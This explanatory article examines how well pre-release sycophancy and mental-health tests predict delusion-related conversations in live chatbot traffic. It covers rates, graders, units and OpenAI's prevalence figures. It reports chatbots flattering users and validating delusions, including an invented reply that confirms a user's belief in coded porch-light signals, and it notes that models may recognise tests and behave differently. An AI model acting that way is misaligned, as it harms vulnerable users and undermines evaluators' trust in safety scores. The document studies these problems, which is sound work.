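# Sycophancy tests before release and delusion-related conversations after it: how well one predicts the other

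## What launch tests and prevalence estimates measure

In research on AI chatbots, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o that was so noticeably sycophantic that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account from the same week, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI conceded in that account that none of its pre-release evaluations had specifically tracked sycophancy.

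Meanwhile, journalists were reporting on people who had developed delusional beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

In a launch test, which OpenAI calls an "offline evaluation", a developer runs the model on fixed or simulated conversations before release and scores its replies. After release, the developer can look for signs of trouble in live traffic, meaning the conversations of real users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of this kind, that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Whether a launch score can predict such an estimate depends first on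 what each measures.

### Flattery and the confirming of a delusion

DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. For example, a person may believe that others are persecuting her, that she has a grand mission, or that someone is in love with her. Psychosis is a wider loss of some contact with reality, and Oxford Health NHS's *Psychosis* lists hallucinations and delusions as its two main symptoms. Mania is a period of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood with raised energy. According to *Mania*, by Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison, it must last at least a week, or any length of time if the person needs to go to hospital.

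A delusion-related conversation is one in which the user shows possible signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. These signs are not a diagnosis, because nobody can identify a week-long change of mood from one chat message, and a novelist drafting a paranoid narrator may type the same words as a person who believes them. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" to the headline phrase "AI psychosis" because it is broader and names a symptom, while "psychosis" suggests a diagnosis.

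In an invented exchange, a user writes that she has not slept for three nights because her neighbour's porch light is blinking messages at her, and that she has filled a notebook decoding them. The chatbot answers, "What a wonderful eye for detail you have. Yes, a pattern like that is meant for you, so keep writing it down." The compliment is ordinary flattery. Without it, the reply would be about as dangerous, because the chatbot would still be telling her that the light is signalling to her and giving her a reason to stay up a fourth night. A better reply could be just as warm. It could say that three nights without sleep would frighten anyone, mention that porch lights blink when a bulb or sensor is failing, and ask who could be with her this evening.

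*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes the same distinction between sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement, and counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model can demonstrably give the right answer. This criterion works for arithmetic, but it has no obvious counterpart for questions such as what a blinking porch light means, where nobody has a correct answer to check against.

Researchers also disagree about whether agreement with a true claim can be sycophantic. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) defines sycophancy by an orientation towards pleasing the user, so a sycophantic reply can be accurate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error either, but warmth, politeness and appropriate empathy alone don't meet its definition. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define the failure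 as inappropriate agreement, in which the model validates something when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. On their account, agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. If two companies used different definitions, they could grade the same replies and publish different rates.

An assistant that tries to comfort a frightened user can easily end up confirming the user's beliefs. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for users' well-being, describes reported cases in which people said they were afraid of what was happening to them and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation of it. Relatives who later read the conversations thought the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for their beliefs.

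### Exposure, failure, incidence and harm

The exposure rate is the share of users or messages that show the sign of interest, whatever the model replies. The failure rate is the share of replies to such messages that break the developer's policy. The incidence of bad replies is the number of policy-breaking replies as a share of all replies. Harm is what happens to the person: a lost job, a hospital admission, or perhaps nothing. An identity ties the three rates together:

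incidence of bad replies = exposure rate × failure rate

If N messages arrive, E of them show signs of delusion, and B of those E get a bad reply, then B/N = (E/N) × (B/E). The identity holds only if exposure (E/N) and failure (B/E) both count messages and use the same E messages. It also leaves out bad replies to messages without a visible sign, such as a grand theory that the chatbot volunteers to a user who had shown no interest in one.

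Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 messages show signs of delusion and that 30% of those get a bad reply. That makes the incidence of bad replies 3 in 100,000. The developer then ships a better model that halves the failure rate to 15%, but exposure doubles to 20 in 100,000, perhaps because more people have started to bring their crises to the chatbot. The incidence is still 3 in 100,000, even though the developer can truthfully announce that the failure rate has halved.

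Exposure and failure may also influence each other. Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest or platonic affinity tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation, though it is unclear from the logs whether such messages prolong conversations or only occur alongside longer ones. If confirming a delusion keeps the user in the conversation, a model that does it less would eventually lower the exposure rate too, and incidence would fall by more than the drop in the failure rate alone implies.

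A launch test estimates a model's failure rate only on a chosen set of cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score called not_unsafe, the share of replies that a grading model finds free of disallowed content. OpenAI built its mental-health test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The same caution applies to the latest figures, which come from tests with simulated users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm (a failure rate of about 1%), compared with 86% for an earlier model (a failure rate of 14%).

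Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) show in *DelusionEval* how much the choice of cases can matter. They replayed chat histories from people who had experienced delusions, choosing stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. The score for delusional behaviour was 86.2% in the original transcripts but 50.3% when they ran GPT-4o afresh on the same histories, even though GPT-4o had written about 64% of the originals. They expected the drop. Some of the original replies were bad partly by chance, and new replies from the same model would not necessarily be as bad. Even the lower figure describes a hand-picked set of troubled conversations, not an ordinary population of users.

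A count of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania estimates exposure, not the quality of the replies. OpenAI's 0.07% figure would have been the same that week even if ChatGPT had answered all of those users perfectly. To estimate the incidence of bad replies, someone has to grade replies from a representative sample of traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, does this and reports bad replies per 100,000 turns.

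None of these instruments measures harm. A person can be unaffected by a bad reply or go into crisis after a good one, and an incidence of 3 in 100,000 is the same whether 300 people get one bad reply each or one person gets 300. It is also difficult to establish a causal link between being in distress and turning to a chatbot, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*. Participants in the chat-log study by Moore, Anthis and colleagues did report psychological harm, but the researchers recruited them because they had reported it, so their logs cannot be used to estimate a rate for anyone else.

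### Messages, conversations and weekly users

Even a correct exposure rate means little without its unit. A chatbot might have 10,000 users who each send 40 messages in a week, in conversations that average eight messages. That makes 400,000 messages and 50,000 conversations. If ten users show signs of delusion, each in four messages of a single conversation, the exposure rate is 0.1% of weekly users, 0.02% of conversations or 0.01% of messages. If two users had sent 20 such messages each instead, the share of messages would still be 0.01%, but the share of users would be 0.02%. No fixed factor converts one unit into another, because the conversion depends on how concentrated the messages are among users and conversations.

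Delusional thinking can appear in a far larger share of users than of messages. All 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues collected showed it, but only 15.5% of their messages did.

Estimated prevalence also depends on the length of the window. If ten different people out of 10,000 users show signs each week, the weekly share is 0.1%, but the monthly share approaches 0.4% with no change in anybody's condition.

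Failure rates also depend on whether they are counted per reply or per conversation. A model that gives a bad reply 5% of the time, independently at each turn, will give at least one in about 64% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰). A developer who reports a 5% failure rate per reply and a critic who reports 64% per conversation might therefore be describing the same model. Real replies are unlikely to be independent, because earlier answers become part of the model's input, so the actual rate per conversation could be far from 64%.

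### Taxonomies, classifiers and graders

Each of these rates depends on a written guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, that defines which signs count and which replies are desired or undesired. OpenAI's mental-health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania along with milder signals such as isolated delusions. Widening a taxonomy to include additional mild signals immediately raises the exposure rate.

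A classifier is a program that applies the part of the guide concerning users by labelling their messages or conversations. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a simple one. The researchers took 1,500 Reddit posts from forums where delusion-related language is common and 1,500 from other forums, turned each post into a list of 384 numbers, and fitted a statistical model that gives any text a score between 0 and 1. They counted every post from the first group of forums as a true case, regardless of its content. On posts held back from training, 94% of those the classifier flagged were true cases (its precision), and it caught 88% of the true cases (its recall, or sensitivity). When two people labelled a sample of 100 posts by hand, their labels matched the forum label 80% of the time.

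Other classifiers are general-purpose language models given written instructions. Moore and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models read each message together with the three before it and score how well it fitted each of 28 descriptions, from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a match was seven for most descriptions and nine for the most serious, where the researchers accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. The estimated prevalence depends on these cutoffs. The model's agreement with human readers was 0.566 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.613 that the humans reached among themselves.

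To judge a reply, the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built at Meta first labels the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested, unverifiable and so on, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags replies that fail to challenge a claim that warranted correction. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 replies. Mental-health replies may be harder to grade. When clinicians rated model replies for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so an automated grader has no single standard to match.

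### What a fair comparison needs

A launch test score and a rate measured after release are comparable only if they use the same definition, grader, population and unit.

Even OpenAI's own mental-health launch test and prevalence estimate use different definitions. The test covers isolated delusions as well as psychosis and mania, while the 0.07% estimate covers only possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania.

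Williams and colleagues freeze the grader's instructions before release and run the same grader on live traffic afterwards. This removes one source of disagreement between the forecast and the rate measured after release, but it cannot show that either is correct. If the grader misses some kind of bad reply, it will miss those replies both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

The population is the hardest thing to match between launch tests and live samples. Test designers deliberately pick difficult prompts and may not think of every situation that users will create. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Live samples are incomplete too. Williams and colleagues studied only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

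A test that falls short of these conditions may still be useful, depending on what it is used to predict. Williams and colleagues distinguish predicting whether a kind of bad reply will become more or less common with the new model from predicting how often it will occur. A set of very hard conversations could exaggerate the failure rate tenfold and still rank two models correctly. Predicting how often bad replies will occur is harder, because a launch test on chosen cases contains no information about how often such cases arise in use. A developer who knew the new model's failure rate exactly would still have to estimate how many such messages its users would send.

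## Launch tests with selected or simulated delusional conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it on delusional conversations from real users or on simulated ones in which another language model plays the user. OpenAI does both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses simulated conversations to measure sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion. Both companies publish their results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its safety testing.

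### Replaying hard conversations

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are fixed sets of conversations from ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI chose conversations that its models were not yet handling well. One set covers mental health, and another covers emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Each contains more than 1,000 conversations, according to OpenAI. Older models wrote the chatbot's replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from these models.

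The model under test receives a conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes a single reply. A grading model then checks whether anything in that reply breaks the policy for the category. The score, not_unsafe, is the share of replies that pass.

In the invented case of the sleepless woman and the porch light, the history might include a dozen replies in which an older model praised her decoding, and end with her message announcing that she knows who is signalling. To pass, the new model has to contradict earlier replies that appear in the conversation as its own.

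OpenAI has published an example of the reply it wants in such cases. Late in a long conversation, a user writes that aircraft are hovering over the house, stealing the user's thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges the user's fear and then states, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It then offers grounding exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

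A reply could fall well short of this and still pass. For example, a curt refusal to discuss the aircraft would probably contain no disallowed content. OpenAI's system card addendum of October 2025 reports the share of replies free of disallowed content, but its blog post of the same day describes what appear to be the same mental-health results as the share of replies that comply with its desired behaviours.

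thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a newsletter review of that model's system card, objects that OpenAI's mental-health scores only record whether the model violated a policy, when the important question is whether the reply helps or harms the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports how the model handles harmless requests, including whether it refuses them or adds judgmental caveats. That check would catch a model that passes by refusing everything. It would not catch one that is polite and compliant but of no use to a person in crisis.

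OpenAI also runs these tests on the model alone, without the safeguards that surround it in ChatGPT, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). ChatGPT can pass a sensitive conversation to a safer model, so some users will get a better reply than the tested model would have written.

### Simulated users

A test with a fixed conversation history ends at the model's new reply, so it can't show how the user would respond. If the model gently questions the porch-light theory, the woman might accept the doubt or accuse the chatbot of siding with the neighbours.

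OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests that continue past that point, which the company calls dynamic evaluations. A simulated user shows signs of distress or delusion, the model under test answers, and the simulated user replies. OpenAI describes these users as realistic but adversarial, meaning they push the model towards a bad reply. It calls the conversations "extended" but doesn't say how many turns they last.

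The dynamic tests also changed the unit of scoring. The grader judges every reply in a conversation, rather than only the last one as in the fixed sets, and the score is the share of all replies that comply with the policy. A score of 0.985 therefore means that 1.5% of replies violated the policy. If violations were independent, about 26% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one.

An adversarial simulated user also represents only one kind of user. A person with a growing delusion may never argue with the chatbot, because it has agreed from the start. A test in which the user always pushes the model to agree could miss a model that confirms a delusion without pressure.

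### Automated audits

Anthropic measures sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion with automated audits. The auditing model works from a short description of a situation instead of a script. It writes the user's messages and adapts them to Claude's answers, so conversations can vary in length. A judging model then reads the finished transcript and scores how strongly it shows each trait on a list.

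If Claude resists a delusional theory in 29 replies and gives in on the thirtieth, OpenAI's method would record about 97% compliance. A judge who scores the whole conversation could reasonably give it a poor mark because Claude gave in at the end, and no formula converts one score into the other.

An average over many audits also depends on the mix of situations. If most simulated users have no delusions, most transcripts will get the best possible score for not encouraging delusions, and the average will look good even if the model does badly with the few users who have them. An audit can find failures that nobody thought to collect, but the results depend on how well a language model can imitate a person losing touch with reality. Its imitations may be more coherent and better spelled than real messages.

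### Clinician agreement and the limits of a grader

All of these methods use a language model as the grader, so its verdicts need checking against human judgement. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies for OpenAI, analysed its models' replies or rated them for safety. They agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement.

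A simple model shows what this implies for a grader. Suppose every reply has a correct verdict, and each clinician independently reaches it with probability p. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 71% gives p ≈ 0.82, and 77% gives p ≈ 0.87. A perfect grader would therefore match an individual clinician only 82 to 87% of the time, because the clinician would be wrong in the remaining cases. It would match the majority verdict of three clinicians about 92 to 95% of the time. A developer's report of 85% agreement with clinicians may therefore describe a flawless grader if the comparison was with individual clinicians, or a typical one if it was with the majority verdict.

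Raw agreement also overstates the raters' reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. If clinicians found 80% of replies undesirable, two people who each randomly labeled 80% of replies undesirable would agree 68% of the time.

In the model, disagreement between clinicians counts as error, but some clinicians may hold different views about treatment, such as how directly to contradict a frightened person. In that case a developer has to choose a school of thought. A consistent lean towards one school does not average out over thousands of replies the way random disagreement does.

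The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the grader did. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and on difficult mental-health conversations (677 in the sample) they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the October 2025 GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated grader, on its own test set, failed that GPT-5 model about 8% of the time and its August predecessor 73% of the time. If the clinicians had also failed the October model 8% of the time, a 39% reduction would put GPT-4o at only about 13%. GPT-4o may really have been that much better than the August model, or the clinicians may have been stricter than the grader or seen easier conversations. The two rates behind the 39% reduction would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI did not publish them.

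Graders also make clear mistakes. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that staff examined the failures in an image-based self-harm test and found replies that the grader had wrongly marked as unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes a low score for hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which the company's policy allows. In both cases, someone checked because the grader had marked replies as failures. When a grader wrongly passes a bad reply, nobody has a reason to check, so such errors could go unnoticed in a score of 0.99 for a long time.

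### Scores from GPT-5.1 onwards

The table below gives OpenAI's mental-health and emotional-reliance scores. Instant models answer quickly, while Thinking models reason at length before answering. Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6. Where OpenAI published another score for a model after its release, the later score follows "then".

| Model | Fixed set: mental health | Fixed set: emotional reliance | Simulated user: mental health | Simulated user: emotional reliance |
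|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.832, then 0.818 | 0.945, then 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 | 1.000, then 1.000 | 0.952, then 0.992 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | 0.985, then 1.000, then 0.984 | 0.992, then 0.995, then 0.987 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | – | 0.985 | 0.985 |
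| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.981, then 0.820 | 0.981, then 0.915 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 0.999, then 0.996 | 0.963, then 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | – | – | 0.991 | 0.953 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, July | – | – | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July | – | – | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | – | – | 0.981 | 0.961 |
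| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | – | – | 0.977 | 0.965 |

The series breaks between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, when OpenAI stopped listing mental health and emotional reliance among its fixed sets and moved them to the simulated-user tests. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models have scores on both kinds of test. On mental health, both tests rank GPT-5.2 Instant first, followed by GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. This agreement is evidence that the scores reflect a real difference between the models and not just a quirk of one test, though it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent laboratories would be, because OpenAI wrote the policies and chose the cases for both. On emotional reliance, both tests put GPT-5.1 Thinking clearly last and show little difference among the other three.

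In the simulated-user series, an unchanged model's score can differ from one system card to the next. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985 on mental health in March 2026, 1.000 in May in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and 0.984 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August updates. In the March card, it scored slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant, which had a perfect score, but according to the May card the two were equal.

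GPT-5.5's mental-health score changed much more, from 0.981 in April to 0.820 in the July card for GPT-5.6. Its apparent failure rate rose from 1.9% to 18%, more than nine times as high. The July figures for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking match those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) to three decimal places. This suggests that OpenAI carried over the old results and reran only GPT-5.5, using either a later version of the model or a changed test. GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a large improvement over GPT-5.5's July score, but it is one percentage point better than the April score.

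In the July card, OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. In August, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to ChatGPT users, because most use happens there. The fall in Sol's score from 0.991 to 0.981 may therefore not be due to a change in the model.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI renamed the Production Benchmarks metric "safe completion rate" and widened it to cover the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI says Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations.

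### Exaggerated errors and exaggerated progress

A test built from conversations in which older models failed can overstate how much a new model has improved, as well as how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose an old model and a new one each give bad replies in 500 of 10,000 sensitive conversations, but only 100 of those conversations are the same. The developer builds its test from the old model's 500 failures. If each model responds to a given conversation the same way every time, the old model scores 0 and the new one scores 0.80, because it fails only the 100 shared conversations. Users as a group would be no better off, since both models fail in 5% of the 10,000 conversations.

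Luck in the selection also adds to the effect, as it did when GPT-4o's fresh replies in *DelusionEval* scored much better than the originals. OpenAI avoids the crudest form of this error by rerunning the older model instead of counting every original reply as a failure. When rerun, the August 2025 GPT-5 model scored 27% on the mental-health set rather than zero. Rerunning the old model doesn't fix the other problem, which is that the developer chose the cases to fit that model's weaknesses.

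The bad replies in the history also distort the score. A new model that would never have praised the notebook has to continue a conversation in which the chatbot already did so a dozen times, so its score reflects how well it recovers from another model's mistakes. That ability is useful when a user returns to an old conversation after an update, but it is a poor guide to how often the new model's own replies would lead to such a conversation.

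GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower on both fixed sets than the October 2025 model it followed, as OpenAI acknowledged at the time, so the selection does not automatically favor newer models. But OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train its models and to track their performance, so training and testing could both miss a type of bad reply that the taxonomies leave out.

### Precision and saturation

OpenAI argues that because the relevant conversations are so rare in live traffic, testing on difficult ones lets it measure progress more precisely. The earlier invented example supports this. In that example, 30% of replies to delusional messages are bad, and these bad replies make up 3 in 100,000 of all replies. If a better model halved both rates, a developer would need to grade about 1.6 million ordinary messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance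 level. With hard conversations, about 120 per model would be enough.

This advantage shrinks as scores approach 1. The developer would need about 2,300 independent test cases per model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% with the same confidence. Every Instant model in the table from GPT-5.2 onwards, and both August versions of GPT-5.6, scored at least 0.977 on the simulated-user mental-health test. OpenAI introduced the simulated users partly because earlier tests had become saturated, meaning that nearly every model scored close to the maximum. But GPT-5.2 Instant, which was already on the market, scored 1.000 in the first table of simulated-user results.

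When two models score near the maximum, a small difference in score can mean that one gives several times as many bad replies. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 on emotional reliance and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.995, so the newer model's failure rate was about seven times as high (3.7% against 0.5%). OpenAI reported that the drop was not statistically significant. At the 5% level, a gap of that size is not significant only if the test amounts to roughly 150 or fewer independent observations per model, as it might if many of the graded replies came from the same few conversations. A test that small could not reliably detect a several-fold increase in the failure rate.

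### Long use and recognising a test

The conversations in OpenAI's fixed sets are typically very long. Critics of launch tests often point out that a short script cannot reproduce weeks of immersion, but this applies less to these sets than to a test made of single questions. OpenAI has also built a separate set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to fail in them. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in those conversations.

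A test that uses a single conversation, however long, doesn't show what happens when ChatGPT carries information about a user from one chat to the next. The porch-light theory, for example, might return on the fourth night as an established fact about her life. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI partly addresses this by testing the model on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, then running them again with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI describes this test for self-harm and violent activities, where the aim is to detect a hidden intention. But a user with a delusion usually states the belief openly, and the danger is that the model has started treating it as true.

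OpenAI also lists a model's awareness of being tested as a limitation of Astra's alignment tests, which check whether the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope. The same problem could affect mental-health tests, probably simulated ones most. A model can more easily recognise a test when a simulated user raises one textbook symptom after another and never switches to an unrelated request, such as asking for a recipe, as a real person might.

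## OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of affected weekly users

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published what it called an initial analysis of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress in a given week. It gave the percentages of weekly users and of messages for psychosis or mania, suicide, and emotional attachment. The last column of the table, which does not come from OpenAI, multiplies the user percentages by the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reported earlier that month.

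| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | – | about 1.2 million |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | – | 0.05% | – |
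| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1.2 million |

Suicide has two rows because OpenAI used a different definition for each percentage. The 0.15% counts users who had a conversation with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. A man who writes that his family would be better off without him could therefore add to the count of messages but not to the count of users. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking is probably above 0.15%, but OpenAI did not publish it.

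The same person can also belong to more than one group. Together, the three groups would make up 0.37% of weekly users, or about 3 million people, if nobody belonged to more than one, and only 0.15%, or 1.2 million, if the groups overlapped as much as possible.

Some news reports did not preserve these distinctions. WIRED's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs of…* (2025) combined the suicide and attachment figures, then separated them a day later. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering Mental Health Crises*, wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, apparently after adding the same two figures. A BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% figure.

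### Flagged messages per flagged user

Combining the percentages of users and messages gives a rough idea of how many worrying messages a flagged user sends. The calculation also needs the average number of messages per user. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of the consumer version by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, report that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is about 26 messages each. Then:

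flagged messages per flagged user = (share of messages ÷ share of users) × messages per user

For psychosis or mania, this gives (0.01% ÷ 0.07%) × 25.7, or about 3.7 messages a week. For emotional attachment, it gives about 5.1. For suicide, it gives at most 8.6, because some of the messages come from users who never explicitly mentioned a plan or intent.

Because of rounding, a published 0.01% could stand for anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the average for psychosis or mania could be between about 1.7 and 5.9 messages. OpenAI also does not say whether its "messages" include the chatbot's replies. If they do, all the averages double.

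An average of 3.7 flagged messages per flagged user could come from very different patterns. For example, if nine in ten flagged users sent one flagged message each, the remaining tenth would have sent about 28 each. Most of the first group might have made a single ambiguous remark, while the second might include people in the very long exchanges that journalists have described. The size of the second group probably matters more for safety than the overall 0.07%, but nobody can calculate it from the published percentages.

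### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI gave no sample size or margin of error, and both matter because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI had found signs of psychosis or mania in ten of 100,000 messages, its estimate would be 0.01%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005% to 0.018%. With 1.1 million messages, roughly the size of the main sample that Chatterji and colleagues used, the interval would narrow to about 0.008% to 0.012%.

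A larger sample would not correct the classifier's mistakes. OpenAI did not publish the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, although it acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

It is also unclear whether the classifier uses only individual messages or also a user's chat history. OpenAI told WIRED that it can take a person's overall chat history into account. For example, a user who has never discussed science and suddenly claims a Nobel-worthy discovery might be showing delusional thinking. If OpenAI counted users this way, the 0.07% may include some whose messages would not look alarming individually. The average of 3.7 flagged messages per user would then mix two methods of detection.

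OpenAI did not break the estimates down by country. Chatterji and colleagues found that use was growing relatively faster in low- and middle-income countries. If the classifier detects distress better in English than in other languages, the measured rate could fall as the mix of users changes, even if users' mental health stayed the same.

OpenAI also did not break the estimates down by model, although ChatGPT users were not all talking to the same one. Tangermann recounts in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after users objected. By October, ChatGPT was also passing some sensitive conversations to safer models. A single figure for all users cannot show whether signs of psychosis were more common among people who used GPT-4o. Even if they were, this might be because vulnerable people preferred its warmer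 tone.

The usage study by Chatterji and colleagues left out deleted conversations, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and users who gave their age as under 18. OpenAI also did not state whether its mental-health estimates had the same exclusions. If they did, the woman in the invented porch-light example could have removed herself from the count by deleting her conversation the next morning.

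OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its taxonomies and methods develop and its users' behaviour changes. It added that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers.

### Comparison with rates in the population

These percentages look low compared with rates of mental illness in the general population. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia and 0.5% have bipolar disorder, the illness most closely associated with mania. The gap is wider for suicidal thoughts. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US advocacy group, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%.

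Much of this gap could come from comparing a week with a year. The share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same users showed them every week, to about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%), if entirely different users did each week. For explicit suicidal planning or intent, the range is 0.15% to 7.8%. OpenAI did not publish how many flagged users reappear from one week to the next, so the yearly share for psychosis or mania could be less than a tenth of the combined 0.8% for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, or more than four times that 0.8%.

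A diagnosis and a sign in text also identify different people. A man whose schizophrenia responds well to medication keeps his diagnosis all year but may never type anything unusual, and someone who is severely ill may ask ChatGPT only for recipes. A woman in her first manic episode may send it dozens of alarming messages weeks before she sees a doctor. The surveys behind figures such as the 12.6% ask every participant about suicidal thoughts, whereas chat logs contain only what users chose to mention. Some users also write about a relative they are worried about, and a classifier can mistake the relative's symptoms for the user's own.

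ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and psychotic illnesses often begin around that age. A fair comparison would need population rates for people of the same ages in the same countries, but the October figures are not broken down by age or country.

The 0.07% may also miss many of the people who prompted public concern. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), a review of whether "AI psychosis" should become a diagnosis, finds that reported cases typically involve delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thinking. Because the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies, it might leave out a man who calmly believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new physics, and who still sleeps and goes to work. The figure could also overstate the number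 of AI-associated delusions, because it includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from it how many of the users have AI-associated delusions.

### Why the figure cannot settle the question of cause

OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a crisis, whatever the cause. Landymore described the estimates more narrowly, as perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that unfold after a sycophantic chatbot has validated someone's delusions.

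Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, some of its users would still become psychotic or manic, and some of those would write about it. If its users had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder at the global rates, about 6.4 million of the 800 million would have one of the two illnesses. If only about one in eleven of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in their messages in a given week, that would account for OpenAI's estimate of 560,000.

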